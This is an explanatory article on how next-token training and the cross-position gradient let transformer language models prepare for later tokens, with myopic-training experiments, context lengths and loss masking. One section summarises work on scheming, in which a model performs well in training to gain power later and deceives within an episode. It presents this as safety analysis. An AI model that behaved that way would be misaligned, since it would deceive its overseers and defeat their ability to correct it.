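# Planning ahead in next-token predictors and the length of the training episode

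## Next-token training and why its time horizon matters

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn by predicting text one small piece at a time. Researchers have asked whether this training also prepares a model for text further ahead, and how far ahead. The question is relevant to both interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and AI safety. Several AI safety arguments about deceptive models depend on the time horizon of training, which is the period over which training pushes a model to do well.

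### Tokens, positions and hidden states

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), an imagined model is given "so long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, software picks one token at random, in proportion to its probability, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

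Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. English text has only slightly more tokens than words, but the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 27 tokens. A position is a token's place in the sequence together with the computation the model does there.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) draw as a row of columns, one for each position. At the bottom of each column, the model replaces the token at that position with a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes up through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, and each layer adds something to it. The vector at each position and layer is called a hidden state. At the top of the column, a final step converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The model uses the same weights (its adjustable numbers) in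 every column, so if it can do a calculation at one position, it can do it at all of them.

Columns exchange information through attention. In each layer, the attention step at position $i$ computes a weighted average

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

in which $v_j$ is a vector derived from the hidden state at position $j$ in the layer below, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. The weight is large where the content at position $j$ matches what position $i$ is looking for, by a measure of similarity that the model learns. A second step, the feedforward network, then does further computation on the result within the column.

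The condition $j \le i$ under the sum makes the attention causal, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired," the model can use "chicken" and "road" when it processes "it", but not "tired". At that point, the sentence could still end in "wide", so the hidden state at "it" may carry some information about both readings. When the model reaches "tired", it can attend to that hidden state but cannot change it.

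A transformer also has a fixed number of layers. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) points out that it therefore does a fixed amount of processing for each token, however hard the token is to predict. If a prediction needs more steps than the layers at one token position can perform, some of those steps must happen at earlier positions.

While a model is writing, an earlier position can affect a later one in two ways, which training treats very differently. The later position can attend to the earlier one's hidden states, and the token produced at the earlier position has become part of the text.

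### The loss and the training step

Training sets the weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the company Meta, has 405 billion of them and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over enormous amounts of existing text, mostly from the web. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and takes the negative logarithm of it. This number is the cross-entropy loss:

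$$L_t = -\ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

If the model gives the true token a probability of 1, the loss is zero. At a probability of 0.25 the loss is $-\ln 0.25 = 1.39$ nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and at 0.01 it is 4.61 nats. The loss depends only on the probability of the true token, so if that is 0.25, the loss is the same however the model spreads the remaining 0.75.

The program then averages the loss over all positions. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.1 to the four true tokens of a passage. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.11 and 2.30 nats, which add up to 4.49 and average 1.12.

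Gradient descent is the method for bringing this average down. For every weight, the program works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the procedure on the next batch of text:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$$

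Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the size of the step. If the slope for one weight is 0.2 and $\eta$ is 0.01, that weight goes down by 0.002.

During pretraining, the model's input is always real text. Suppose the passage is "so long and thanks for all the", and after "for" the model puts most of its probability on "your". The program computes the loss for "all" and continues with "all" in the input. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice of always giving the model the correct history, instead of its own best guess, teacher forcing. They compare pretraining to the mathematician Claude Shannon's guessing game, in which a player guesses a passage piece by piece and is told the right answer after each wrong guess.

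Teacher forcing closes one of the two routes, because the model's outputs never enter the text during training. The token the model favours at one position therefore doesn't affect its input at the next. Later positions can still use the hidden states from earlier ones, as they can when the model is writing. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that discussions of next-token prediction often conflate training with writing. Critics commonly object that small errors compound as a model writes. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that this objection assumes an accurate next-token predictor, and that on certain classes of task teacher forcing fails to produce one.

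### Why the training looks short-sighted

Each term in the loss concerns a single token. The term at position 10 measures only how well the model predicts token 11, not token 12 or the end of the paragraph. On this description the training is short-sighted, usually called "myopic" in the literature. Yet language models write proofs whose early steps set up the late ones, and stories whose endings follow from their openings. In 2025 Anthropic reported evidence that its model Claude picks out candidate rhyme words before writing the line that leads up to them. Wu and colleagues trace the difficulty to the hidden states, because transformers store information at one position that later positions use, although the loss at each position depends only on the prediction made there.

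Part of the puzzle is resolved by the fact that the next-token losses add up to the loss on the whole passage. In the four-token passage above, the probability of the whole passage is $0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.01125$, and its negative logarithm is 4.49, which is the sum of the four losses. The same holds for text of any length. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) concludes that, if one ignores how much computation is needed, doing well on next tokens and doing well on whole documents are the same task. The separate losses are not independent of each other, which the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives as the main difference from ordinary classification, where the examples are independent.

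However, real models have limited computation, and the equivalence then breaks down because predicting the next token well sometimes requires more work than a model can do at the moment of prediction. Cao and Vempala's example is a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that can write the sentence in any order can choose the primes first and multiply them to get the number. A language model that is given the number first has to factor it, and if factoring is as hard as mathematicians generally assume, a model of any given size will fail once the numbers are large enough.

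Cao and Vempala prove a theorem about how much coherence a low loss guarantees under such limits. It concerns a checking program that reads a piece of real text followed by $k$ further tokens and flags continuations that break some rule real text obeys. Let $\alpha$ be the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags real ones. If $\alpha$ is above zero, lowering the probability of the flagged continuations, one block of $k$ tokens at a time, reduces the average loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, that is 0.00025 nats per token. So if a somewhat larger model cannot reduce the loss by even that much, no checker of limited size can achieve a difference of $\alpha$ or more, whatever rule it checks.

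The model size required by the theorem grows only polynomially with $k$ and does not depend on the length of the document, but the bound on running time grows at least exponentially with $k$. The proof also concerns recurrent networks, an older design that carries a working memory from token to token, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at a given size. Even so, the theorem gives a good reason to expect that a loss made of single-token terms will favour coherent passages. It does not address how a transformer comes to divide the work among its positions.

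### Why the horizon matters for safety

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a "schemer" if it understands that it is in training and performs well there to gain power later. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for somewhat-better-than-human models with coherent goals and an understanding of their situation, if developers train them with standard methods on varied, long tasks. Schemers have goals that extend beyond the training episode, which he defines roughly as the period over which training actively pressures a model to optimize. Other models may care only about reward within the episode. They can also deceive if doing so earns them more reward before the episode ends, but they have no reason to give up that reward for something after it ends.

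The end of the episode matters because training acts directly only on what happens before it. Carlsmith imagines a model with five minutes to solve a mathematical problem. The model's goal gives more weight to somebody solving the problem eventually than to its being solved today, so it spends the five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within a century. Training penalizes this because it lowers the model's score on the episode. Training would not penalize a goal that extended past the episode without lowering that score.

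To apply this argument, one has to know where the episode ends. In reinforcement learning, which developers use in the later stages of training, the model writes a complete response and a reward function scores it, for instance by checking the answer to a math problem. People naturally call one response, one chat or one game an episode. Carlsmith warns that this unit need not be the one over which training applies pressure.

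Pretraining has neither a reward nor a named episode. The same is true of supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, in which developers show the model instructions together with good answers. The loss is again cross-entropy, computed only on the answer's tokens. Carlsmith's question still applies at these stages, because he uses "reward" loosely for whatever feedback determines the gradient. If the episode were a single token, a model that prepared for its next sentence would already be preparing for something beyond the episode, but if the episode were the whole training sequence, the same preparation would be ordinary good performance.

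More than one thing can have a horizon. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, the training of models like GPT is not myopic about thinking or about accuracy across the sequence, but it does not account for the consequences of the model's outputs, because the training text does not depend on the model's actions.

Next-token training raises two questions about planning ahead. The first is whether gradient descent shapes the computation at each position only to predict the next token, with later positions using whatever happens to be useful (the "breadcrumbs" account), or also to help with later predictions ("pre-caching"). The second is whether training ever favours outputting a token because of the text that will follow from it.

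The sentence about prime factors shows how different these are. A model that starts factoring as soon as it reads the number, before the word "are", is doing computation early for use in later predictions. If the model is instead writing the sentence itself and picks a number whose factors it already knows so that the rest will be easy to predict, it is choosing an output for its later effect.

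## How the loss at later tokens trains earlier computation

A model predicts a late token partly from hidden states at earlier positions, so when gradient descent lowers the loss on that token, it also adjusts the computation that produced those hidden states. How far back the gradient reaches depends on how developers split and score the training text.

### The sum of the losses

In the four-token passage above, the separate losses added up to the negative logarithm of the passage's probability. This follows from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If $x_1$ is a marker that starts every text, then

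$$p(x_2,\dots,x_{n+1}\mid x_1)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\ln p(x_2,\dots,x_{n+1}\mid x_1)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}L_t$$

The identity is exact for any model, good or bad, and does not assume that the tokens are independent. "Per-token loss" and "whole-sequence loss" are therefore two names for the same total, with the same gradient. A developer who scored each text once, by its total probability, would get the same trained model. Training programs usually divide the total by $n$ to get an average, but for sequences of equal length this rescales the gradient without changing its direction.

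### Separate weights for each position

To work out which losses train which computation, Wu and colleagues keep the positions apart with a simple device. A real transformer has a single set of weights $\theta$ for all positions. They pretend that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. Because attention is causal, the loss at position $j$ depends only on the copies at positions 1 to $j$, and the total is

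$$\ell(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_j)$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, averaged over the training texts.

They then set all the copies equal again. By the chain rule of calculus, the slope of the total with respect to the shared weights is the sum of its slopes with respect to each copy. Suppose that $f=\theta_1\theta_2$ and that both copies equal 3. A small increase in either copy alone raises $f$ at a rate of 3. Increasing both together raises it at a rate of 6, which is the slope of $\theta^2$ at 3. For the loss, the same rule gives

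$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

with every copy equal to $\theta$. For a text with four positions, the terms form a triangle:

| | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Loss at 3 | Loss at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 1 | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_4$ |
| Weights at 2 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3$ | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_4$ |
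| Weights at 3 | 0 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3$ | $\nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_4$ |
| Weights at 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_4}\ell_4$ |

The four terms on the diagonal train the computation at each position to predict that position's next token. The six terms to the right of the diagonal are the cross-position gradient, which trains the computation at one position to lower the loss at a later one. Wu and colleagues identify these six terms as the training signal for pre-caching.

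As a sequence gets longer, the off-diagonal terms soon outnumber the others. A sequence of 8,192 positions has 8,192 terms on the diagonal and about 33.6 million off it. The count is a poor guide to the combined strength of the off-diagonal terms, since many of them may be close to zero or cancel out. Training includes the later losses unless developers deliberately change the program to leave them out. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, works backwards from the total loss and, at each hidden state, adds up the slopes from everything that used it.

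Because of teacher forcing, no term in the table measures what would have followed if the model had written a different token.

### The route through keys and values

Attention carries the signal from one position to another. In each attention step, the model multiplies the hidden state $h_i$ at every position $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. For a later position $j$ and an earlier position $i$, the similarity between $q_j$ and $k_i$ determines $\alpha_{ji}$, the weight of $v_i$ in the average $a_j$ that position $j$ receives.

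Let $g_j$ be the slope of the loss at position $j$ with respect to $a_j$. The signals that reach the earlier position's value and key are then, apart from a constant scaling factor in the second,

$$\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial v_i}=\alpha_{ji}\,g_j \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial k_i}=\alpha_{ji}\,\big(g_j\cdot(v_i-a_j)\big)\,q_j$$

The value's signal changes the information that position $i$ passes on, and the key's signal changes how much weight position $j$ gives that information. If the loss would fall with more of $v_i$ in the average, gradient descent moves the key closer to the query. Both signals are proportional to the attention weight. If a later position gives an earlier one a weight of 0.3, 30 percent of the later position's slope goes back through the value, compared with 0.1 percent for a weight of 0.001.

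The signal passes from the key and the value into the hidden state $h_i$ and down through the column at position $i$, where it adjusts the attention and feedforward weights in all the layers below. In the last layer, the signal does not reach a position's query, attention output or feedforward step, because these affect only that position's own prediction.

The signal can also take several hops. A loss at position 4 can reach position 1 directly, through position 2, through position 3, or through position 3 and then position 2. Wu and colleagues write the full gradient as a sum over all such paths. Each hop uses up one attention layer, so a path cannot have more hops than the model has layers.

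The diagonal of the table depends partly on whether the matrices that produce keys and values are assigned to the earlier or the later position. They act on the earlier hidden state, but the later position uses the results. Wu and colleagues assign them to the later position, so when they cut the cross-position gradient in their experiments, the later losses still train how the model reads earlier hidden states, but no longer train what those hidden states contain.

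### A toy case with two positions

A simple model with two positions shows what the cross-position gradient does. Position 1 stores one number, $h$, and has the loss $(h-1)^2$, which is lowest at $h=1$. Position 2 can only copy $h$ and has the loss $(h-3)^2$, which is lowest at $h=3$.

The slope of the total loss with respect to $h$ is

$$2(h-1)+2(h-3)$$

where the second term is the cross-position gradient. The slope is zero at $h=2$. Each position then has a loss of 1, for a total of 2. If the training program drops the second term, $h$ settles at 1. The loss at position 1 falls to zero, but the loss at position 2 rises to 4, and so does the total.

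Suppose that $h$ has already reached 1 and the program restores the missing term. The loss at position 1 then has a slope of 0, and the loss at position 2 has a slope of $-4$. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves $h$ to 1.4. This raises the loss at position 1 from 0 to 0.16 and lowers the loss at position 2 from 4 to 2.56. The prediction at position 1 gets worse because gradient descent reduces the total loss, which falls from 4 to 2.72.

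The more later positions use $h$, the more their combined loss influences its value. If nine later positions each copy $h$ and each have the loss $(h-3)^2$, joint training gives $h=2.8$. Position 1 then has a loss of 3.24 and each later position has a loss of 0.04, for a total of 3.6. If the cross-position gradient were cut, $h$ would be 1 and the total loss would be 36.

Now let position 1 store a second number, $k$, which only position 2 copies, so that the loss at position 2 is $(k-3)^2$. Joint training gives $h=1$ and $k=3$, and both losses are zero. Preparing for position 2 has cost position 1 nothing. Yet the preparation depends entirely on the cross-position gradient, because $k$ has no effect on the loss at position 1. With the gradient cut, $k$ stays wherever it started. If that was 0, position 2 keeps a loss of 9 however long the training lasts. (In a transformer, where all positions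 share their weights, such a feature could still get some training from positions where it is immediately useful.)

So far position 2 could only copy, but later positions in a real model can also compute. If position 2 in the example with a single number $h$ adds an adjustable weight $b$ to what it copies, its loss becomes $(h+b-3)^2$. With the gradient cut, $h$ settles at 1 and $b$ at 2, and both losses are zero again. This is a simple case of the breadcrumbs account, since position 1 computed $h$ only for its own prediction and position 2 learned to use it. Cutting the gradient does harm only where the later position's own computation cannot make up for the missing preparation.

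### When preparation costs present accuracy

In the toy case, ordinary training gives up accuracy at position 1 only when both predictions have to share one number. Similarly, in a transformer, giving up some accuracy on the next token lowers the summed loss only if the present and later predictions compete for limited capacity. This capacity consists of the space in the hidden states, and also the weights and layers that compute what goes into them. A model with unlimited capacity could prepare for every later token without making any present prediction worse.

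Wu and colleagues distinguish two effects of training a model without the cross-position gradient. Each position may predict better because its computation is trained only for its own prediction, which they call the myopia bonus. Later positions may predict worse because no earlier computation was trained to help them, which they call the myopia malus. With one shared number, the loss at position 1 falls from 1 to 0 and the loss at position 2 rises from 1 to 4, so the bonus is 1, the malus is 3, and the total loss rises by 2. With two numbers, the bonus is zero. A small rise in total loss can mean that the normally trained model prepares a lot but helps later predictions only slightly more than it harms earlier ones, or that it prepares little and has little need to.

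Real hidden states are large but finite. In the language model DeepSeek-V3, each hidden state has 7,168 numbers, and the model has 61 layers (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The hidden states at each position have to hold the information used for the current prediction and any information that later positions will read. The amount of spare capacity should vary from token to token. In the earlier sentence about prime factors, "are" is easy to predict once the number is complete, so most of the capacity at that point is free for work on the factors.

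There is some evidence that, in small models, preparing for later tokens competes with predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, without the cross-position gradient. It predicted better than the ordinary version at the start of a text but fell behind as the text grew longer. They attribute the early lead to the model's ability to devote all its computation to the next token.

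An experiment with larger models suggests the opposite. DeepSeek's developers trained models with and without an added loss for predicting the token after next at each position. If the models had been short of capacity, the added loss should have made next-token prediction worse. On a standard collection of test text, a model with 15.7 billion weights scored 0.729 bits per byte both with and without the added loss (bits per byte is the next-token loss in different units, so lower is better). A model with 228.7 billion weights improved very slightly with the added loss, from 0.658 to 0.657. The larger model's score also rose from 44.5 to 53.7 percent on HumanEval, a test of programming, but fell from 67.5 to 66.6 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Training the models to predict one more token ahead therefore did not visibly worsen next-token prediction. The comparison cannot rule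 out that preparing for later tokens in general does so, because the models without the added loss already received the cross-position gradient.

### How far back the signal reaches

The cross-position gradient stays within a single training sequence. Training programs cut text into sequences with a maximum length, the context window, and a loss in one sequence has no route to hidden states in another. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* shows how much this can matter for a long text. With its chapter headings removed, the novel has 283,267 tokens, and at a window of 8,192 tokens it arrives as 35 fragments, as Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, calculates. No loss in the final chapter then trains the computation done on the first. (For pretraining, the window is one candidate for the length of the training episode.)

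Developers usually begin with short sequences and lengthen them late in training. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), DeepSeek-V3's successor (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), and Reflection's Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). K stands for roughly a thousand tokens and M for a million.

| Report | Sequence length at first | Later lengths |
|---|---|---|
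| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 4K | 8K, then up to 128K |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 4K | 32K, then 128K |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 4K | 16K, 64K, then 1M |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 16K | 32K, then 512K |

The stages with long contexts can be a very small part of training. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens at a context length of 16K and 850 billion at 32K, but only 100 billion at 512K, about 0.4 percent of the total. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at 4K, then for 1,000 steps each at 32K and 128K, or about 63 billion tokens per stage. Nearly all the training therefore came from losses at most a few thousand tokens after the computation they trained in DeepSeek-V3, and at most a few tens of thousands in Beam.

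Where a long document is cut also affects which earlier positions a later loss can reach. During pretraining, Beam's developers cut long documents at points that varied from one pass over the data to the next, so neighbouring passages separated on one pass might share a sequence on another. In the later stages, they kept documents whole and left out any that were too long. The loss at any token could then reach every earlier position in the document.

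In some recent models, a position cannot read every earlier one, which limits the direct routes for gradients within a sequence. Most layers in the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model read the latest 128 positions in full and everything further back only in compressed form. One kind of layer merges keys and values in groups of four and reads 512 of the merged entries. Entries outside those 512 receive no gradient from the reading position through that step, although another layer or a chain of intermediate positions may still provide a route. Through the 128-token windows alone, chains across the model's 43 layers could reach back about 5,500 tokens.

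A model can read earlier hidden states without sending a gradient back through them. Transformer-XL, from 2019, processed long texts in segments and kept the hidden states of the previous segment in memory. The next segment could attend to these states, but training treated them as constants, so the loss in one segment did not train the computation in the segment before it. Wu and colleagues stop the gradient in the same way between all positions when they train without the cross-position gradient.

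### Packed documents

Many documents are much shorter than the window. Freeburg mentions a web corpus with a median document of 244 tokens, and an 8,192-token sequence has room for 33 documents of that length. Early training programs filled the unused space with empty tokens, which wasted computation. Programs now usually join several documents into one sequence, which is called packing.

With ordinary causal attention, positions in one document can read the documents packed before it, so a loss in a recipe may send a gradient into the hidden states of an unrelated news story. If the two were packed together at random, nothing in the story can help much with predicting the recipe, so the gradient has little useful preparation to train. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) described this arrangement as standard practice at the time, citing the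 GPT-3 paper among others. A document mask instead blocks attention between documents, so the gradient terms between them are zero and each document has its own triangle of terms.

Masking has since become more common. *FlashCP* (2026) describes packing with masking as widely adopted for large-scale training on long sequences. DeepSeek-V3's developers allowed attention between packed documents in pretraining and blocked it in fine-tuning. For DeepSeek-V4, they blocked it in pretraining too. Beam's developers also block it, and they leave the first token of each new document out of the loss so that the model isn't trained to predict the start of one document from the end of an unrelated one. But masking is still not universal. The main comparison of attention designs in *Screening Is Enough* (2026) left it off because some of the fast attention software did not support it.

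Masking has a modest measured benefit for ordinary text. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean model, reports that a small test model averaged 44.48 percent on benchmarks with the mask and 43.38 percent without it. Meta found that the mask made little difference in Llama 3's standard pretraining but was important in continued training on very long sequences.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that masking attention between documents gave a better loss for ordinary packing. When the packed documents were related, such as news articles on the same event, leaving attention open had a large benefit, but only when the model trained on the same data more than once. A hidden state in one related article can hold something useful for the next, and the cross-position gradient can train it to do so.

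### Fine-tuning that scores only the response

In supervised fine-tuning, the program reads the whole conversation but usually counts only the losses on the assistant's answers. In the notation of the previous section, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t}m_{t+1}\ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $m_{t+1}$ is 1 if the token $x_{t+1}$ belongs to an answer and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is the number of answer tokens. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives essentially the same formula, without the division by $M$.

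Suppose a 20-token prompt is followed by a 5-token answer, and only predictions of the answer's tokens count toward the loss. Position 20, the last in the prompt, has its own loss because it predicts the first token of the answer. Positions 1 to 19 have no loss of their own, so their diagonal terms in the triangular table are zero, but each still receives gradients from the five losses at positions 20 to 24. These cross-position gradients are all that trains the computation at those 19 positions. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), which proposes a new model design, states that the mask selects which losses count and that gradients from the assistant's losses still flow back through user messages, system instructions and tool outputs.

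All positions share the same weights, so as a side effect, anything the model learns at answer positions also changes how it processes prompts. If each position had its own copy of the weights and no gradient flowed between positions, the copies at positions 1 to 19 would stay as pretraining left them.

Many recent model reports describe this kind of masking. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) replaces the label of every token in the system prompt and the user's message with −100, which makes the loss function skip that token. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish model, also excludes control tokens from the loss. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that, like DeepSeek's, learns to predict further tokens as well as the next one, and applies the mask to both kinds of prediction. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) packs conversations into sequences of 131,072 tokens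 and keeps each series of tool calls and results together in one example, so losses on the assistant's later actions can train how the model processes earlier results.

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) argues that leaving the prompt out of the loss may make a model worse at understanding unfamiliar prompts, and proposes separate weights for the prompt and response losses. Any prompt weight above zero restores the diagonal terms, so prompt positions are again trained to predict their own next tokens. In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) tested a range of prompt weights on training data with short answers. Weights between 0.01 and 0.5 gave the best results on multiple-choice questions and short answers, while weights near 1 worked better for long answers. They measured benchmark performance, which does not show how much the hidden states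 on the prompt changed.

Masking can also extend to the assistant's own earlier turns. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. For the direct version, the loss covers every assistant turn in a conversation. For the reasoning version, the loss covers only the final assistant turn and its reasoning, and the earlier turns serve as context. In a three-turn example, the computation at the first two answers is therefore trained only by the loss on the third turn. To get more out of each conversation, the developers also turn it into as many as five examples that end at successive assistant turns, so an answer that is context in one example can be scored in another.

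## Training with the cross-position gradient removed

Training a model without the cross-position gradient is the most direct way to find out what that gradient contributes. Wu and colleagues did this in 2024 and compared the results with ordinary training. Models trained without the gradient failed on an artificial task where preparing for later tokens helps. On ordinary text, a small model trained without it did only slightly worse, and the difference seemed to grow with model size.

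### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for why hidden states hold information that later positions use. In pre-caching, training shapes that information for later use, while in breadcrumbs, it is left over from predictions at the current position.

If a text begins in French, a model has to recognise the language to predict the second word. All later positions can use that result, so it is a breadcrumb. A model that starts factoring early in the sentence about prime factors is pre-caching.

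A single model can do both, so it is useful to ask how much each contributes. The experiments measure how much worse a model predicts when nothing in its training encourages pre-caching.

### How myopic training works

Myopic training runs the model over a text as usual, but at each attention layer it copies the hidden states and treats the copy as constant. Each position's own key and value come from its original hidden state, but the keys and values it uses from earlier positions come from the copy. The copy contains the same numbers as the original, so a model with given weights makes the same predictions under myopic and ordinary training.

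This method differs from ordinary training in the backward pass. The gradient of the loss at position 4 passes down through the column at position 4 and contributes to the weight update. Where position 4 attended to position 2, the gradient still reaches the matrices that produce keys and values, but it stops at the copied hidden state and doesn't reach the computation that produced it. The program then updates the shared weights using only the terms on the diagonal of the triangular table above.

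Some developers remove a similar gradient for practical reasons. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) describes models that generate video block by block and store keys and values for each finished block. Losses on later blocks train how the model reads these keys and values, but not the computation that produced them. Restoring this gradient is computationally demanding because it links the computation for each block to all the blocks before it.

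### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

If each position had its own weights, a model would be myopic when no position could lower its own loss by changing its own weights. With shared weights, the definition needs more care, because a change to the weights also changes the computation at earlier positions, and that would let preparation back in. Wu and colleagues therefore hold the past fixed. In the notation used earlier, weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

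$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

Here all earlier positions use $\tilde\theta$, and only the position making the prediction may use different weights $\theta$. The weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if no choice of $\theta$ gives a lower total loss than $\tilde\theta$ itself.

The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best model of any kind:

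$$\min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}}\ell(\tilde\theta)-\min_{\theta}\ell(\theta)$$

The gap cannot be negative. The breadcrumbs hypothesis amounts to the claim that it is small. The gap depends on both the model design and the kind of text, so the same transformer can have a large gap on one task and almost none on another.

A second measure, the local myopia bonus, concerns one particular trained model with weights $\theta^*$:

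$$\hat c(\theta^*)=\max_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*)-\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*,\theta)\big]$$

To estimate how much present accuracy a trained model gives up to prepare for later tokens, Wu and colleagues freeze the model and train a second one of the same design that reads the frozen model's hidden states for all earlier positions. The second model benefits from any preparation in the frozen model but does none itself. If it predicts much better than the frozen model, the frozen model was giving up present accuracy for that preparation.

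The reported gaps are differences between pairs of training runs, so they only estimate the quantity in the definition. A theorem supports using myopic training for this purpose. For some step size, myopic training reaches weights that satisfy the definition if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), its slope never changes too abruptly, and it is "forward-biased". Roughly, the last condition means that the loss depends more on the weights at the present position than on the weights at earlier ones.

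Without forward bias, myopic training can diverge even on a simple loss. Let $x$ be the weights at earlier positions and $y$ the weights at the present one, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(y-2x)^2+\frac{1}{2}x^2$. This loss is convex and smooth, with its minimum where both weights are 0. Myopic training uses only the slope for $y$, which is $y-2x$, and then copies the new value to $x$. Starting from $x=y=1$ with a step size of 0.1, the shared weight moves to 1.1, then 1.21, and keeps growing. Ordinary training uses both slopes, and the shared weight goes to 0.

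Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible for transformers because the past affects a prediction only through attention. Convexity is a stronger assumption, and the losses of real neural networks do not satisfy it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a given myopic run has found the best myopic model.

### A task that requires preparation

The artificial task uses sequences of 64 random numbers $x_1,\dots,x_{64}$, drawn from a normal distribution. Each number comes with a flag $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At each position, the model has to produce

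$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)x_n$$

The answer is the current number if the flag is 0, and a sum of sines of the ten previous numbers if the flag is 1.

The models have two layers. An efficient solution computes $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first layer at every position $n$, then uses attention in the second layer to add up the ten previous sines, which is easy because attention computes weighted averages. But $\sin(10x_n)$ doesn't help at position $n$, where the answer is either $x_n$ itself or a sum over earlier numbers. So only the losses at later positions can train the model to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$.

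Without preparation, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and compute the sum of their sines in a single feedforward step. Each sine goes through a full wave whenever $x$ changes by about 0.63, and a network of limited size approximates the sum of ten such sines much less accurately than it computes one.

Wu and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 30 million sequences for each of four values of $p$. They used the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. They divided the loss by $p$ because only a fraction $p$ of the answers depend on the sum.

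| Training | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always answers zero scores 1.26. At $p=1$, the myopic model did no better than that, while the ordinary model was almost perfect.

At $p=0.01$, the ordinary model learned to compute the sines even though about 90 percent of them would never be used. A given sine is needed only if at least one of the next ten flags is 1, and the probability that none of them is 1 is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$.

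The hidden states confirm that the ordinary models solve the task in this way. After the first layer, a linear formula can recover $\sin(10x_n)$ from the hidden state at position $n$, but not the sines of earlier numbers. After the second layer, it can recover the earlier sines too, and they all lie along a single direction, as expected if the model had stored their sum. The formula could not have computed the sine from $x_n$, because the two have almost no linear correlation.

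The experiment shows that gradient descent can produce pre-caching in a transformer. It cannot show how often predicting ordinary text requires pre-caching, because Wu and colleagues designed their task to be very hard to solve without it.

### Multiplication and padding with zeros

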